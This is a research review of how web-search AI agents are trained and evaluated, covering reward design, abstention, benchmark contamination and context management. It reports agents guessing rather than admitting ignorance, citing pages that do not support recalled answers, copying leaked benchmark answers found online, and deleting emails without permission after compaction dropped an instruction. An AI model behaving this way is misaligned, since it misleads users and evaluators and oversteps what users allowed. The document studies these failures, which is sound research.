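Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaining the Evidence* that rewarding models only for their final answers (an outcome reward) can make their sourcing worse. When trained this way on questions with many linked clues, the models made fewer and fewer tool calls. They learned to find an answer that fitted the last few clues and skip the rest. On questions from the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, the 30B model cited an average of 3.8 pages before reinforcement learning and 3.5 after it.

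Their alternative breaks each question into separate statements. The perfume question would give two: Curious is a perfume by a certain singer, and that singer was born in a certain place. A statement counts only if the response names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and it links to the final answer, directly or through other supported statements. The reward is

R = 0.7 · R_answer + 0.3 · R_answer · R_statements

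R_answer is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. R_statements is the share of statements that count, divided by the highest such share among the attempts at that question. A wrong answer still scores 0. A right answer scores 0.7 with no support and 0.85 with half as much support as the best-supported attempt.

| 30B model, BrowseComp score (%) | 64,000-token context | 128,000-token context |
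|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.2 | 20.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 16.0 | 18.9 |
| Outcome and statement rewards | 17.9 | 24.8 |

The models trained with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and both kinds of reward helped at that length. When the limit was doubled to 128,000, the model trained only on answers did worse than it had before training, while the other model made good use of the extra tokens. This second model also cited more pages (4.3 on average) and supported more statements. But on average only 5.2 out of about 10 statements met all the conditions, which left much of the reasoning behind its answers without a traceable source.

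The extra reward has to be reserved for right answers. When Zhang and colleagues also gave it to wrong answers, a 4B model's BrowseComp score fell from 17.5% to 13.3%. Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, using models without tools. Rewarding correct intermediate steps worked best when the final answer was also right and accuracy was not falling. This may help explain why the retrieval reward in the follow-up to Search-R1, which went only to wrong answers, did so little.

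The method has weaknesses. It relies on another AI model to judge the statements, although that model agreed with human reviewers on 95.1% of the 164 statements they checked. The method also needs questions that can be divided neatly into clues, and many real requests cannot be divided this way.

Other process rewards try to identify the useful searches within an attempt. In *EG-GRPO* (2026), a judge model identifies the first search that found each necessary fact, and only that search earns credit. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) tests whether the model used its search results. It compares how likely the model's next reasoning and query are with the latest results visible and with them hidden. If hiding the results makes no difference, the model probably ignored them.

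None of this helps if the model never reaches a good source. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested search agents with "echoes", passages that repeat a claim and crowd out the primary evidence. With eight echoes, agents accepted the repeated claim in 70–85% of attempts where they missed the primary evidence, but in 25–34% of attempts where they found it. The echoes filled the top results, and the agents stopped searching too soon. Training on a corpus without echoes never rewards a model for searching past them.

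### Searches the model did not need

Under exact match, a correct answer earns the same reward after four searches as after one. In the perfume example, the model already had its answer before the third search. Jin and colleagues describe that search as checking its work, but it used time and context without changing the answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 checked its work even more, and often ran past its 128,000-token limit as a result, despite the penalty for length.

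If training penalised every search equally, the model could avoid the penalty by never searching. *SAAS* (2026) instead has the model attempt each training question with and without search to work out whether it needs to search. The method penalises any search when the model can answer from its weights, and only redundant searches when it can't. It repeats the comparison throughout training, because a question that once required a search may not require one later. The penalties start only after the model has learned to reason with search.

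Reducing tool calls conflicts with good sourcing. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a falling number of tool calls was a sign of carelessness. An answer from memory may be correct and take little compute, but it gives the user no page to check, and it may be out of date on recent topics.

### Admitting that nothing turned up

The clearest fault of exact-match scoring is that it rewards guessing. Suppose a model has searched, found nothing, and could guess with a 5% chance of being right. The guess earns 0.05 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so training favours the guess.

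Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, compared a 7B Qwen model with a version that other researchers had trained to search using only a correctness reward. Both had instructions to say "I don't know" if they could not solve a question. The original said this 18.75% of the time and the trained version 3.65%, but the test had only 80 questions, so the drop was from 15 admissions to about three. Accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25%. *EchoSpec* provides stronger evidence of such a drop, because it removed the information needed to answer the questions. Within 100 steps of Search-R1 training, the rate at which a 7B model declined to answer them fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run.

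*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) therefore treats declining to answer as a valid final output. The reward for declining is hard to set. If it is a flat 0.5, a model that is right less than half the time can get more reward by declining than by answering. Liu and colleagues observed this in a 3B model, which declined 53.1% of questions and got only 30.6% right.

The paper's own method gives a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" only when all the model's attempts at a question have failed. Early in training, it usually withholds the reward even then, so that the model first learns to search. Later, it withholds the reward when the attempts produce many different answers, a sign that the model is still exploring. Trained this way, the 3B model declined to answer 16.8% of questions and got 44.8% right, almost the same accuracy as with a correctness reward alone (45.1%).

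On the 7B model, the rules reduced average accuracy over four question sets from 51.7% to 50.5%. But when the model did give an answer, it was right 57.8% of the time instead of 51.7%. This tradeoff is worthwhile wherever a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. However, a model trained only for correctness could solve about 23% of the questions this model declined. Liu and colleagues used a local copy of Wikipedia from 2018, so it is unclear how well the method works on the open web, where it is harder to know that an answer isn't there.

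### Training a model to write notes

If a search helps, it does so within the same attempt, but a note may help only much later, when the model faces a question that requires it. Training then has to credit the reward to a decision the model made many steps earlier.

*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) sets this up as a repeated choice. The conversation arrives in chunks of about ten exchanges. At step *t*, the model sees a new chunk *x*ₜ and selected notes from its existing memory *M*ₜ, and decides on changes *a*ₜ. The harness then makes those changes:

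*M*ₜ₊₁ = T(*M*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Each competing attempt needs its own copy of the memory, or one attempt's notes would affect another's score. Later steps must also start from notes the model wrote, not from an ideal set prepared by the developer, so that anything the model left out affects those steps.

Researchers have tried several rewards. According to *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), a system called Mem-α rewards the model that writes the notes for success on later tasks and leaves the retriever unchanged, so any improvement must come from better notes. *DeltaMem* (2026) gives more immediate feedback by comparing the memory with a reference version after each update. It also rewards the model for finding the relevant old notes when it adds or changes one. The paper notes that an earlier system, Memory-R1, trained directly on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, so a good score on that benchmark is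 weak evidence of how the system would handle unfamiliar conversations.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) has the results closest to the memory files in this report. It gives the model a folder and ordinary file commands, and rewards it only for completing the task. Across four test environments, the trained 4B model had the highest average success rate, ahead of special memory tools, memory systems that needed no training, and models trained to summarise their context. The paper attributes this to the base model's existing familiarity with files, which training could build on.

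In a case study, the trained model wrote a note, then read and used it after the original text was no longer in its context. All of this took place within one task for one user, so the training did not cover situations like the train example, where the model needed its note about the wedding a week later, in a new session. The largest model had 9 billion weights.

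## How reliable answers found by searching are

Search makes models noticeably better at hard factual questions. In December 2025, DeepSeek published scores with and without search on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of difficult academic questions written by experts around the world.

| Model | Without search (%) | With search (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.1 | 40.8 | 15.7 |
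| GPT-5 | 26.3 | 35.2 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.7 | 32.0 | 18.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 37.7 | 45.8 | 8.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 23.9 | 44.9 | 21.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 19.3 |

The two columns may not be strictly comparable. *DeepSeek-V3.2* states that its HLE scores cover only the text-only questions, but doesn't repeat this for the scores with search. The prompt also affects the results. With the exam's official template, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 23.9% without search instead of 25.1%. DeepSeek may also have copied some rivals' scores from their reports, since its BrowseComp figure for MiniMax M2 is the one MiniMax had published. These details can't explain gains of 15 or 20 points, but they could explain a lead of a point or two over another model.

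All six models are now old. The September 2026 launch post for a much newer one, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives these scores:

| Model | BrowseComp (%) | HLE with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not given | 65.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 | 63.6 |

OpenAI tested its own models and reports each model's best score at any effort setting. These rows have no note saying who tested the Claude models. In November, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ranked two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, first and second overall (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), so the September scores no longer describe the strongest models.

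Search may now add less on HLE than it did in 2025. Tabbit, a website that relays Anthropic's figures, lists scores without tools of 60.9%, 57.8% and 56.6%, apparently for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5. Tools would then add only 4.1, 6.0 and 7.0 points. These figures are second-hand, although Tabbit's scores with tools match OpenAI's. One likely reason is that newer models already know more of what earlier models had to look up.

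### How BrowseComp makes questions hard to answer and easy to check

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions on subjects including entertainment, science, history, politics and geography. Their writers started with an answer and then wrote a question that leads to it, which *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) calls inverted construction. One question asks for the name of a learning institution and gives clues including a three-day event it held in 2002 and a graduation ceremony it held in 2003.

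If 10,000 institutions could fit the general description, someone with no lead might have to investigate them one by one, because no search engine has an index of three-day events in 2002. Someone who already has a name only needs to check a few clues about that institution. The answer is also short, so a grader can compare it with the reference in seconds. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers confirmed that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's deep research could solve the questions.

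Checking that an answer fits is much easier than proving that no other answer does. A question writer who starts with one school may not know that another held the same events in the same years. *LiveBrowseComp*, a newer test of the same kind, used several models to suggest alternative answers to each question, and people then checked whether any of them also fitted. This catches some ambiguous questions, but it can't rule out an alternative that no model suggested.

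The format leaves out many of the questions people ask. "Which train should I book for the wedding?" has several defensible answers, depending on how early the woman wants to arrive and what she wants to pay. A disputed fact makes a poor test question because the grader needs a single right answer. *LiveBrowseComp* also excludes facts that might change within 90 days, such as league standings and box-office revenue, which are among the things people most need to look up. BrowseComp gives the same credit for a correct answer from an official record as for one from an anonymous forum post. We can therefore learn from a score of 91.5% how often a model finds a short, settled answer when one exists, but much less about how well it weighs conflicting evidence.

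Running all 1,266 questions takes a lot of computing, so few outsiders can check the companies' scores. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* therefore uses a sample of 120 questions, half for developing agents and half for testing them. With 60 test questions, one more correct answer raises the score by 1.7 points.

### Answers the model already knew

Models can answer some BrowseComp questions correctly without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* removed all tools and gave each model four attempts at each question. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. With tools, their scores were close, at 73.0% and 69.8%, but search had added 28.5 points to MiniMax's score and 49.4 to DeepSeek's.

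Counting the best of four attempts overstates how many questions a model would answer correctly from memory in one attempt. The test also can't show where the knowledge came from. A model may have learned the facts from ordinary web pages, or its training data may have included the questions and answers. Either way, some newer models can answer a good share of these questions without looking anything up, while ChatGPT couldn't answer them when people wrote them.

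To measure searching on its own, the researchers commissioned 335 new questions. Each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the test. The facts came from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes, and the researchers left out events that had received wide coverage. Three people tried each question, and the researchers discarded it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. Without tools, every model scored below 2%.

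The researchers ran 11 models in the same harness, with a search engine, a page reader, a tool for running code and a limit of 250 steps. The table shows scores for eight of the models, averaged over four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp (%) | LiveBrowseComp (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 (ByteDance) | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
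| GLM 5.1 (Zhipu) | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

The paper's summary gives the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the drops in its results range from 13.8 to 35.8. The ranking also changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 came last of the 11 models on BrowseComp but sixth on the new questions, ahead of GLM 5.1, which had scored 16.6 points higher on BrowseComp.

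To test whether the new questions were simply harder, the researchers gave both sets to people who could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. This is good evidence that much of the drop occurred because models could no longer rely on what they already knew. That may not explain all of it, because fewer pages discuss an obscure event from last month, and people may be better than models at finding them. The paper predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so it is unknown how far their BrowseComp scores of over 90% would fall on recent facts.

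### When to search and when to stop

The results on recent facts suggest that a model will nearly always be wrong if it answers from memory when it should have searched. It is harder to establish how often models make this mistake in ordinary use. BrowseComp gives them little opportunity to make it, because every question plainly calls for a search. Measuring it would require mixing questions the model can safely answer from memory with questions that only seem safe, such as who holds an office that changed hands last month.

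On easier tests, agents can make the opposite mistake of searching a lot for little gain. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an open search agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on medical questions with web search off and then on. On the 1,273 questions of MedQA, search raised its accuracy from 89.0% to 91.3%, a net gain of 29 correct answers. With search on, the agent took 8,344 turns (rounds of reasoning, usually followed by a search or a page visit), or about 288 for each extra correct answer. On MedXpertQA, a harder set, accuracy rose from 28.5% to 40.6%, with about 84 turns for each extra correct answer.

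Some of the MedQA searches were worthwhile. A doctor may want a source to check the answer against even when the model is right, and the model can't predict with certainty which questions it will get wrong. Still, most of the searches would have been of little benefit to someone waiting for an answer.

Models also have to decide when they have searched enough. *LiveBrowseComp* found that models finished many BrowseComp questions in very few turns, as they might if they already suspected an answer and ran a search or two to confirm it. They finished far fewer of the new questions that quickly, and searched for longer. Stopping after a quick confirmation saves time if the suspected answer is right, but the confirming page may repeat the model's mistake, like the echoes that misled agents in *EchoSpec*.

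### Weak sources and unsupported citations

A model can do worse with poor search results than with no search at all. *LiveBrowseComp* tested this with a fixed library of documents in which other researchers had labelled the ones that support each answer. It removed the supporting documents, leaving only irrelevant ones and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't support the right answer. The models could search as usual but couldn't find good evidence.

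| Model | No tools (%) | Search without supporting documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average of six models | 26.1 | 6.2 |

MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of questions correctly from memory at least once in four attempts. After searching a library that contained no support for those answers, it answered only 8.0% correctly by the same measure.

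*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that misleading documents led the models to abandon answers they already had. That is probably part of the explanation, but a low score could also reflect caution. A model that has a likely answer, searches for support, and finds none has some reason to withhold it, and a withheld answer scores the same as a wrong one. The difference matters to users, because an admission that the search found nothing is useful, while a confident answer based on a misleading document is dangerous. The experiment also removed every supporting document, which rarely happens on the open web, where the usual problem is a mix of good and bad pages. It included no pages written to manipulate a model.

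Models often don't use the evidence they find. With the supporting documents back in the library, the researchers checked whether evidence that a model had retrieved appeared in its reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. It did 32.2% of the time for DeepSeek-V3.2, 31.5% for Kimi K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM 5.1. Some of the unused evidence may have repeated what the model had already found, so leaving it unused didn't necessarily lead to an error. More than half of the models' queries depended on information that first appeared in their own reasoning, and the share exceeded 60% in later rounds.

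This makes citations harder to trust. A model may recall an answer and then cite a page that seems relevant, and readers will wrongly assume that the answer came from that page. In the perfume example, the model could correctly name McComb, Mississippi, as the singer's birthplace and cite a page about her albums that never mentions where she was born. BrowseComp would mark the answer as correct.

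Citation accuracy is the share of cited claims that the cited pages support. A model can score well on it by citing only its safest claims, so evaluations also need to measure the share of all claims that cited pages support. If an answer makes ten claims and gives citations for six, and the cited pages support five of those, its citation accuracy is 5/6 (83%), but cited pages support only 5/10 (50%) of all its claims.

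The results of Zhang and colleagues in the previous section are closer to the second measure. Even with their extra reward for supported statements, only about half of the model's statements passed the test. That test was stricter than a plain check of citations, and its questions were deliberately complicated, unlike everyday requests. Still, the result shows why a model's accuracy on final answers can't be used to judge how reliable its citations are.

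### How errors compound

Long searches give a model many opportunities to go wrong. Suppose a task has *n* steps, all of them must succeed, each succeeds with probability *p*, and success at one step doesn't affect the others. The chance that the whole task succeeds is

P = *p*ⁿ

If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the model would complete the task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Raising reliability to 99% per step would increase this to about 82%, so small improvements at each step can greatly improve results on long tasks.

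This calculation is usually too pessimistic for search, because it assumes that no error can be repaired. Suppose the model checks each step, notices a fraction *d* of its errors, and gets one more try whenever it notices one. The chance of getting past a step becomes

*p* + (1 − *p*) · *d* · *p*

The first term covers steps that succeed on the first try, and the second covers steps that fail but succeed on a single retry after the model detects the error. If the model detects half its errors, the chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 36% to 59%. Detecting 80% raises it to 79%. These rates are assumptions, but they show how much even an imperfect check can help.

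Many steps in a search aren't essential. A badly worded query wastes some time, but the next one may work. If one page is missing, another may have the same fact. Later results can also correct a poor first choice, as in the train example.

The evidence-use figures also fit poorly with a strict chain. DeepSeek-V3.2 used supporting evidence only 32.2% of the time. If a question required two pieces of evidence and the model had one chance at each, it would succeed about 10% of the time, but it scored 51.4% on BrowseComp. Knowledge from training accounts for some of the difference, and repeated chances to find and use the same fact probably account for more.

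Checking works less well when the check relies on the original mistake. A model that has settled on the wrong singer will search for that singer's birthplace, find a reliable page, and correctly confirm an irrelevant fact. Such errors tend to occur together in the same attempts rather than independently. As a result, more attempts are free of errors than the formula predicts, but the flawed ones are harder to correct. Checks can also cast doubt on correct answers, as may have happened when models gave up correct answers because the library had nothing to support them.

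BrowseComp questions suit backtracking unusually well because the model can check a candidate answer against every clue and start again if it fails one. A model summarising the evidence on a disputed medical treatment has no such check, so if it misreads an early study, later sources may not reveal the mistake.

### When the test answers are on the web

Benchmarks are usually public, so a model that can search the web may find the test it is taking. Wang and colleagues call this search-time contamination and distinguish three degrees. In the mildest, a search returns links to sites that host the benchmark or similar exam questions. In the second, the agent gets a page with the question's wording or its source passage, but no answer. In the most serious, the page has both the question and the answer. While working on a medical question, Tongyi DeepResearch found the answer on Chegg, a study-help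 site, then abandoned its reasoning and copied that answer.

The researchers looked for the first kind of leak by matching web addresses against a list of patterns, and for the second by searching for long stretches of shared text. For the third, they had DeepSeek V4 Pro judge whether a page gave away the answer. On one set with human labels, it caught 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms, so the true rates may be somewhat higher than reported.

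| Test | Questions with the answer leaked (%) | Accuracy without web search (%) | Accuracy with web search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| MMLU, medical | 7.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| Medbullets | 3.0 | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| MedQA | 2.7 | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| HLE, medical | 2.0 | 15.4 | 24.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9 | 28.5 | 40.6 |

These results are for Tongyi DeepResearch, and another agent may find leaked answers far more often. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60% of a sample of 100 MedQA questions, while Tongyi did so for 2.7% of the full set.

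A leaked answer usually helped, but not always. Wang and colleagues describe accuracy after a leak as above 95% regardless of the test's difficulty, but the agent got only 72.7% of the 22 MedXpertQA questions with leaked answers right. On MedMCQA, it got 97.5% right after finding a leaked answer and 84.4% right after finding only links to benchmark or exam sites. If that 13-point gap held for every MedMCQA question with a leaked answer, leaks would have added about 3 points to the score. Search raised the score by almost 15 points, so most of the gain would have come from something other than leaks. This agrees with the paper's estimate that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on biology and chemistry questions from HLE.

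Such estimates may understate the effect of a leaked answer, because they assume that the questions with leaks are about as hard as the others. Those questions may be harder, since an agent searches longer when it is struggling and so has more time to find a leaked answer. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 90.2% on questions where it never reached a benchmark or exam site and 86.1% on those where it did, which suggests that the second group was harder.

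BrowseComp has the same problem. In 2026, Anthropic slightly lowered Claude Opus 4.6's scores on it after finding more cases where the model had reached answers in unintended ways.

Wang and colleagues recommend running tests in a closed environment without the leaked pages, publishing the agent's searches so that others can inspect them, and keeping questions private or generating new ones. A closed environment makes leaks easier to control but doesn't test how a model handles the live web. New questions allow testing on the live web, but only for a while. *LiveBrowseComp* used facts that were at most 90 days old when researchers built it in spring 2026, and they have since put the questions online. Claude Fable 5.1, which has training data up to June 2026, could already have learned some of the answers.

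## What is kept when the context window fills up

Hard questions take many searches, and every page the model opens stays in its context unless the harness removes it. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave search agents two typical tools. One returned ten results per query, each with a title, URL and short description, and the other opened a page.

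Suppose that a set of results takes 1,000 tokens and a page takes 5,000 (roughly 3,750 English words). Suppose also that the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning and tool calls each time it searches and opens a page. Each round then costs 6,500 tokens. A window of 128,000 tokens might divide up like this:

| Use | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions, tool descriptions and the question | 3,000 |
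| Space kept free for final reasoning and the answer | 25,000 |
| Space for searching | 100,000 |

100,000 ÷ 6,500 ≈ 15.4

The model can read 15 pages before its context window fills up. With the million-token window of *DeepSeek-V4*, it could read 149. The page tool that Xia and colleagues used saves space by returning only the evidence relevant to the model's goal. If the tool cut each page to 1,000 tokens, the smaller window would last for 40 rounds. However, an extract can omit a detail that the model needs later.

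### Accuracy before the limit

Models often fail well before they fill their context windows. On 100 BrowseComp questions, the open model GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its attempts by giving up or by offering a wrong answer in openly uncertain terms. None of its attempts ran out of context or turns. When Xia and colleagues prompted the model to keep searching, up to twice per attempt, the rate fell only to 57.8%.

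Many researchers call this loss of accuracy in long contexts "context rot". Its effect is hard to separate from that of question difficulty, because an agent searches longest on the questions it finds hardest. Xia and colleagues did find such failures on questions that the same model usually solved. They examined GLM-4.7 more closely and found that, among attempts of similar length, those with more steps that made no progress generally failed more often. Among attempts with a similar share of these steps, the longer ones generally failed more often. Earlier failures in the context may therefore make the model more likely to fail, but these findings are correlations.

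Experiments that add text to the context suggest that the content of the added text affects accuracy more than its length. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), ordinary filler did not reduce accuracy at finding a fact in 32,000 tokens. Replacing the filler with statements worded like the evidence cut accuracy to between 11% and 21%, at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the loss came from statements that gave a different value for the same fact, and a single such statement multiplied the loss by at least nine.

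Newer models also handle irrelevant text well. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded a set of puzzles with other, unsolved puzzles. When the prompt grew from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0%, which was not statistically significant. But the shorter prompt was already long, so the test doesn't measure how the first 99,000 tokens affected accuracy.

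Search results are rarely irrelevant in this way. An agent looking up a train may collect last year's timetable, this year's timetable and a blogger's recollection of both. Conflicting statements like these are the kind that harm the agent's answers, and a longer context window leaves room for more of them.

### Four ways to make room

Suppose the woman going to York asks the assistant to plan trains and hotels for twelve relatives, and to book nothing until she approves. Early on, the model opens a notice on the railway's website and reads that engineering work adds an hour to Saturday's trains from London. After the model has read fifteen more web pages, the context window is nearly full. The model still needs to know about the delay, and the woman may want the notice's web address so she can check it.

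**Clearing old tool results.** The harness can delete the text of pages the model has already read. This is a form of context editing, which removes selected old material while the task continues. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version that clears the oldest results first and replaces each with a short placeholder. By default, this version starts clearing when the prompt passes 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses. The tool calls stay visible.

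The statement about engineering work therefore disappears, unless the model repeated it in a message or in reasoning that the harness retains. The address is still in the call that opened the notice, so the model can reopen the page and find the statement again if the page hasn't changed. If the model had only seen the delay in a list of search results, the address would disappear too, because the call would contain just the query. Her instruction not to book anything stays in her message, word for word.

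**Compaction.** The harness can instead ask a model to summarise the work so far, then continue from the summary alone. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever a compaction discards does not reach the model in later steps of the session. A good summary would record the delay, the address and the instruction, while a poorer one might note that "Saturday trains are slow" and move on to hotels. The model could find the notice again by searching, but the woman's instruction is not on any website. If the summary omits it and the harness has kept no copy, she would have to give it again.

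**Some harnesses restart the model with only the question.** They delete the whole history of tool calls and the model begins again, a method DeepSeek calls "Discard-all". Versions differ in what they keep. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a report on a medical search agent, keeps the original question and a minimal task description, while Xia and colleagues also kept the last tool result. The method is still in use. The harness in *Jais 3* (2026), a November report on an Arabic-centred model, applies it when the context reaches 95,000 tokens.

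The model loses both the delay and the notice's address and has to find them again. It may also repeat failed searches. But it keeps the woman's instruction in full, because that was part of her original request. For a rule stated at the start, discarding everything else can be safer than summarising.

**Writing key facts to a file first.** Before the harness removes anything, the model can save the delay, the address and the instruction in a memory file. When a developer turns on the tool described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Anthropic automatically warns the model that its context might be reset at any moment and that it could lose any progress it hasn't recorded. The model can read back what it saved with one tool call, but what happens to the rest depends on which other method the harness uses. For long-running agents, Anthropic suggests using the file together with compaction.

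### DeepSeek's experiment

The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* compares several of these methods on BrowseComp. More than 20% of the test cases exceeded the model's 128,000-token window, so DeepSeek intervened at 80% of the window (102,400 tokens). It tried summarizing, Discard-all, and discarding the first 75% of the tool-call history. It also tried running several separate attempts and choosing the one with the fewest steps.

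Without any of these methods, the model scored 51.4. Summaries raised the score to 60.2 but took an average of 364 steps, which DeepSeek considered inefficient. Discard-all scored 67.6, about the same as running separate attempts, and took far fewer steps.

The gain of 16.2 points is surprisingly large. If 20% of cases had exceeded the window and all of them had failed, 81% of them (16.2 ÷ 20) would have had to succeed with Discard-all to produce that gain. The true share of long cases was somewhat higher than 20%. The early trigger also gave a fresh start to attempts that would have ended between 102,400 and 128,000 tokens, some of which might have given a wrong answer.

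DeepSeek-V3.2's score of 51.4 is behind GPT-5's 54.9 in the same table, but its score of 67.6, which DeepSeek marks as using context management, is far ahead. DeepSeek warns that comparisons should account for the computing each method uses.

*AgentSwing* (2026) tested the same model with a different harness, which intervened when the window was 40% full and allowed up to 400 turns. Discard-all again did best on BrowseComp, scoring 58.0, compared with 52.0 for keeping only recent material and 48.5 for summaries. On Humanity's Last Exam, summaries did best, scoring 43.5 to Discard-all's 42.0. Starting again may work better only on puzzles like BrowseComp's, where the model can spend dozens of steps on one wrong candidate and a correct one is easy to check.

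*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on another open model, measures the work each method took by counting steps, while Xia and colleagues counted tool calls.

| Model and sample | Method | BrowseComp (%) | Steps or tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3.5 Flash, 200 questions | Summary | 57.0 | 131 |
| Step 3.5 Flash, 200 questions | Discard-all | 66.0 | 302 |
| Step 3.5 Flash, 200 questions | Several agents | 68.5 | 721 |
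| GLM-4.7, 100 questions | None | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| GLM-4.7, 100 questions | Summary | 49.0 | 62.8 |
| GLM-4.7, 100 questions | Discard-all | 46.0 | 46.3 |
| GLM-4.7, 100 questions | Sub-agents | 44.0 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 100 questions | None | 35.0 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 100 questions | Summary | 46.6 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 100 questions | Discard-all | 44.6 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 100 questions | Sub-agents | 54.0 | 57.4 |

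With sub-agents, the main model hands part of the task to another run of the model, which has its own context and returns only a summary. Of the methods Xia and colleagues tested, this was the best for Qwen3.5, the stronger of the two models they compared, and among the worst for GLM-4.7.

Much of the improvement in the table comes from searching for longer. For Step 3.5 Flash, the score rises with the number of steps, and the last 2.5 points took 419 more steps. For a fairer comparison, Xia and colleagues gave an agent without context management the same amount of work, spread over several attempts. They discarded attempts that ended in doubt and took a vote among the rest. The best form of context management still scored higher on BrowseComp. On xbench-DeepSearch, where agents gave up less often, separate attempts did as well or better.

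Summarising earlier doesn't necessarily solve more questions either. When Xia and colleagues lowered the summarisation trigger for Qwen3.5 from 64,000 tokens to 32,000, the share of attempts that ended in giving up or an unsure wrong answer fell from 20.2% to 2.4%. But the share that reached no answer rose from 16.0% to 38.0%, so accuracy only went from 45.0% to 46.6%, which is within the variation between runs.

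These methods help less on harder questions. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark with larger search spaces, the best combination was Discard-all with a check of every condition before answering. It raised the score by 14.03 points on BrowseComp but by only 6.8 points on LoHoSearch, to 16.82%.

### Anthropic's evaluation

Anthropic launched context editing and the memory tool on September 29, 2025. In *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, it reported that context editing alone improved performance by 29% over the baseline on an internal set of complex search tasks, and that using both improved it by 39%. In a separate 100-turn web-search test, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have run out of context.

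These results are hard to interpret. Anthropic ran the tests on its own product and gave no baseline score, number of tasks or margin of error. It also didn't say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. If the baseline was 40%, a relative gain of 29% would bring it to 51.6%, while a gain of 29 points would bring it to 69%. Anthropic reported results for the memory tool only in combination with context editing. If the gains are relative, adding the memory tool raised the score with context editing by about 8% (1.39 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 1.08).

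The direction of the result is plausible because the independent search experiments also show gains from removing old material, but they don't test whether notes add to those gains.

### Instructions lost in summaries

Search benchmarks put the whole task in one question and score only the answer, so they can't detect when a summary omits an instruction such as "book nothing until I approve". Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of loss with an email inbox in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). They asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. After 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the context, and the user sent a message such as "continue".

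Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%). When the summary lost the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 28 of 75 sessions (37%).

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long conversations, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Retention was higher with shorter contexts. On one collection of agent tasks, it reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the context grew towards 100,000. Calling an instruction important also helped, but the best wording on those tasks achieved only 38.3% retention at full length.

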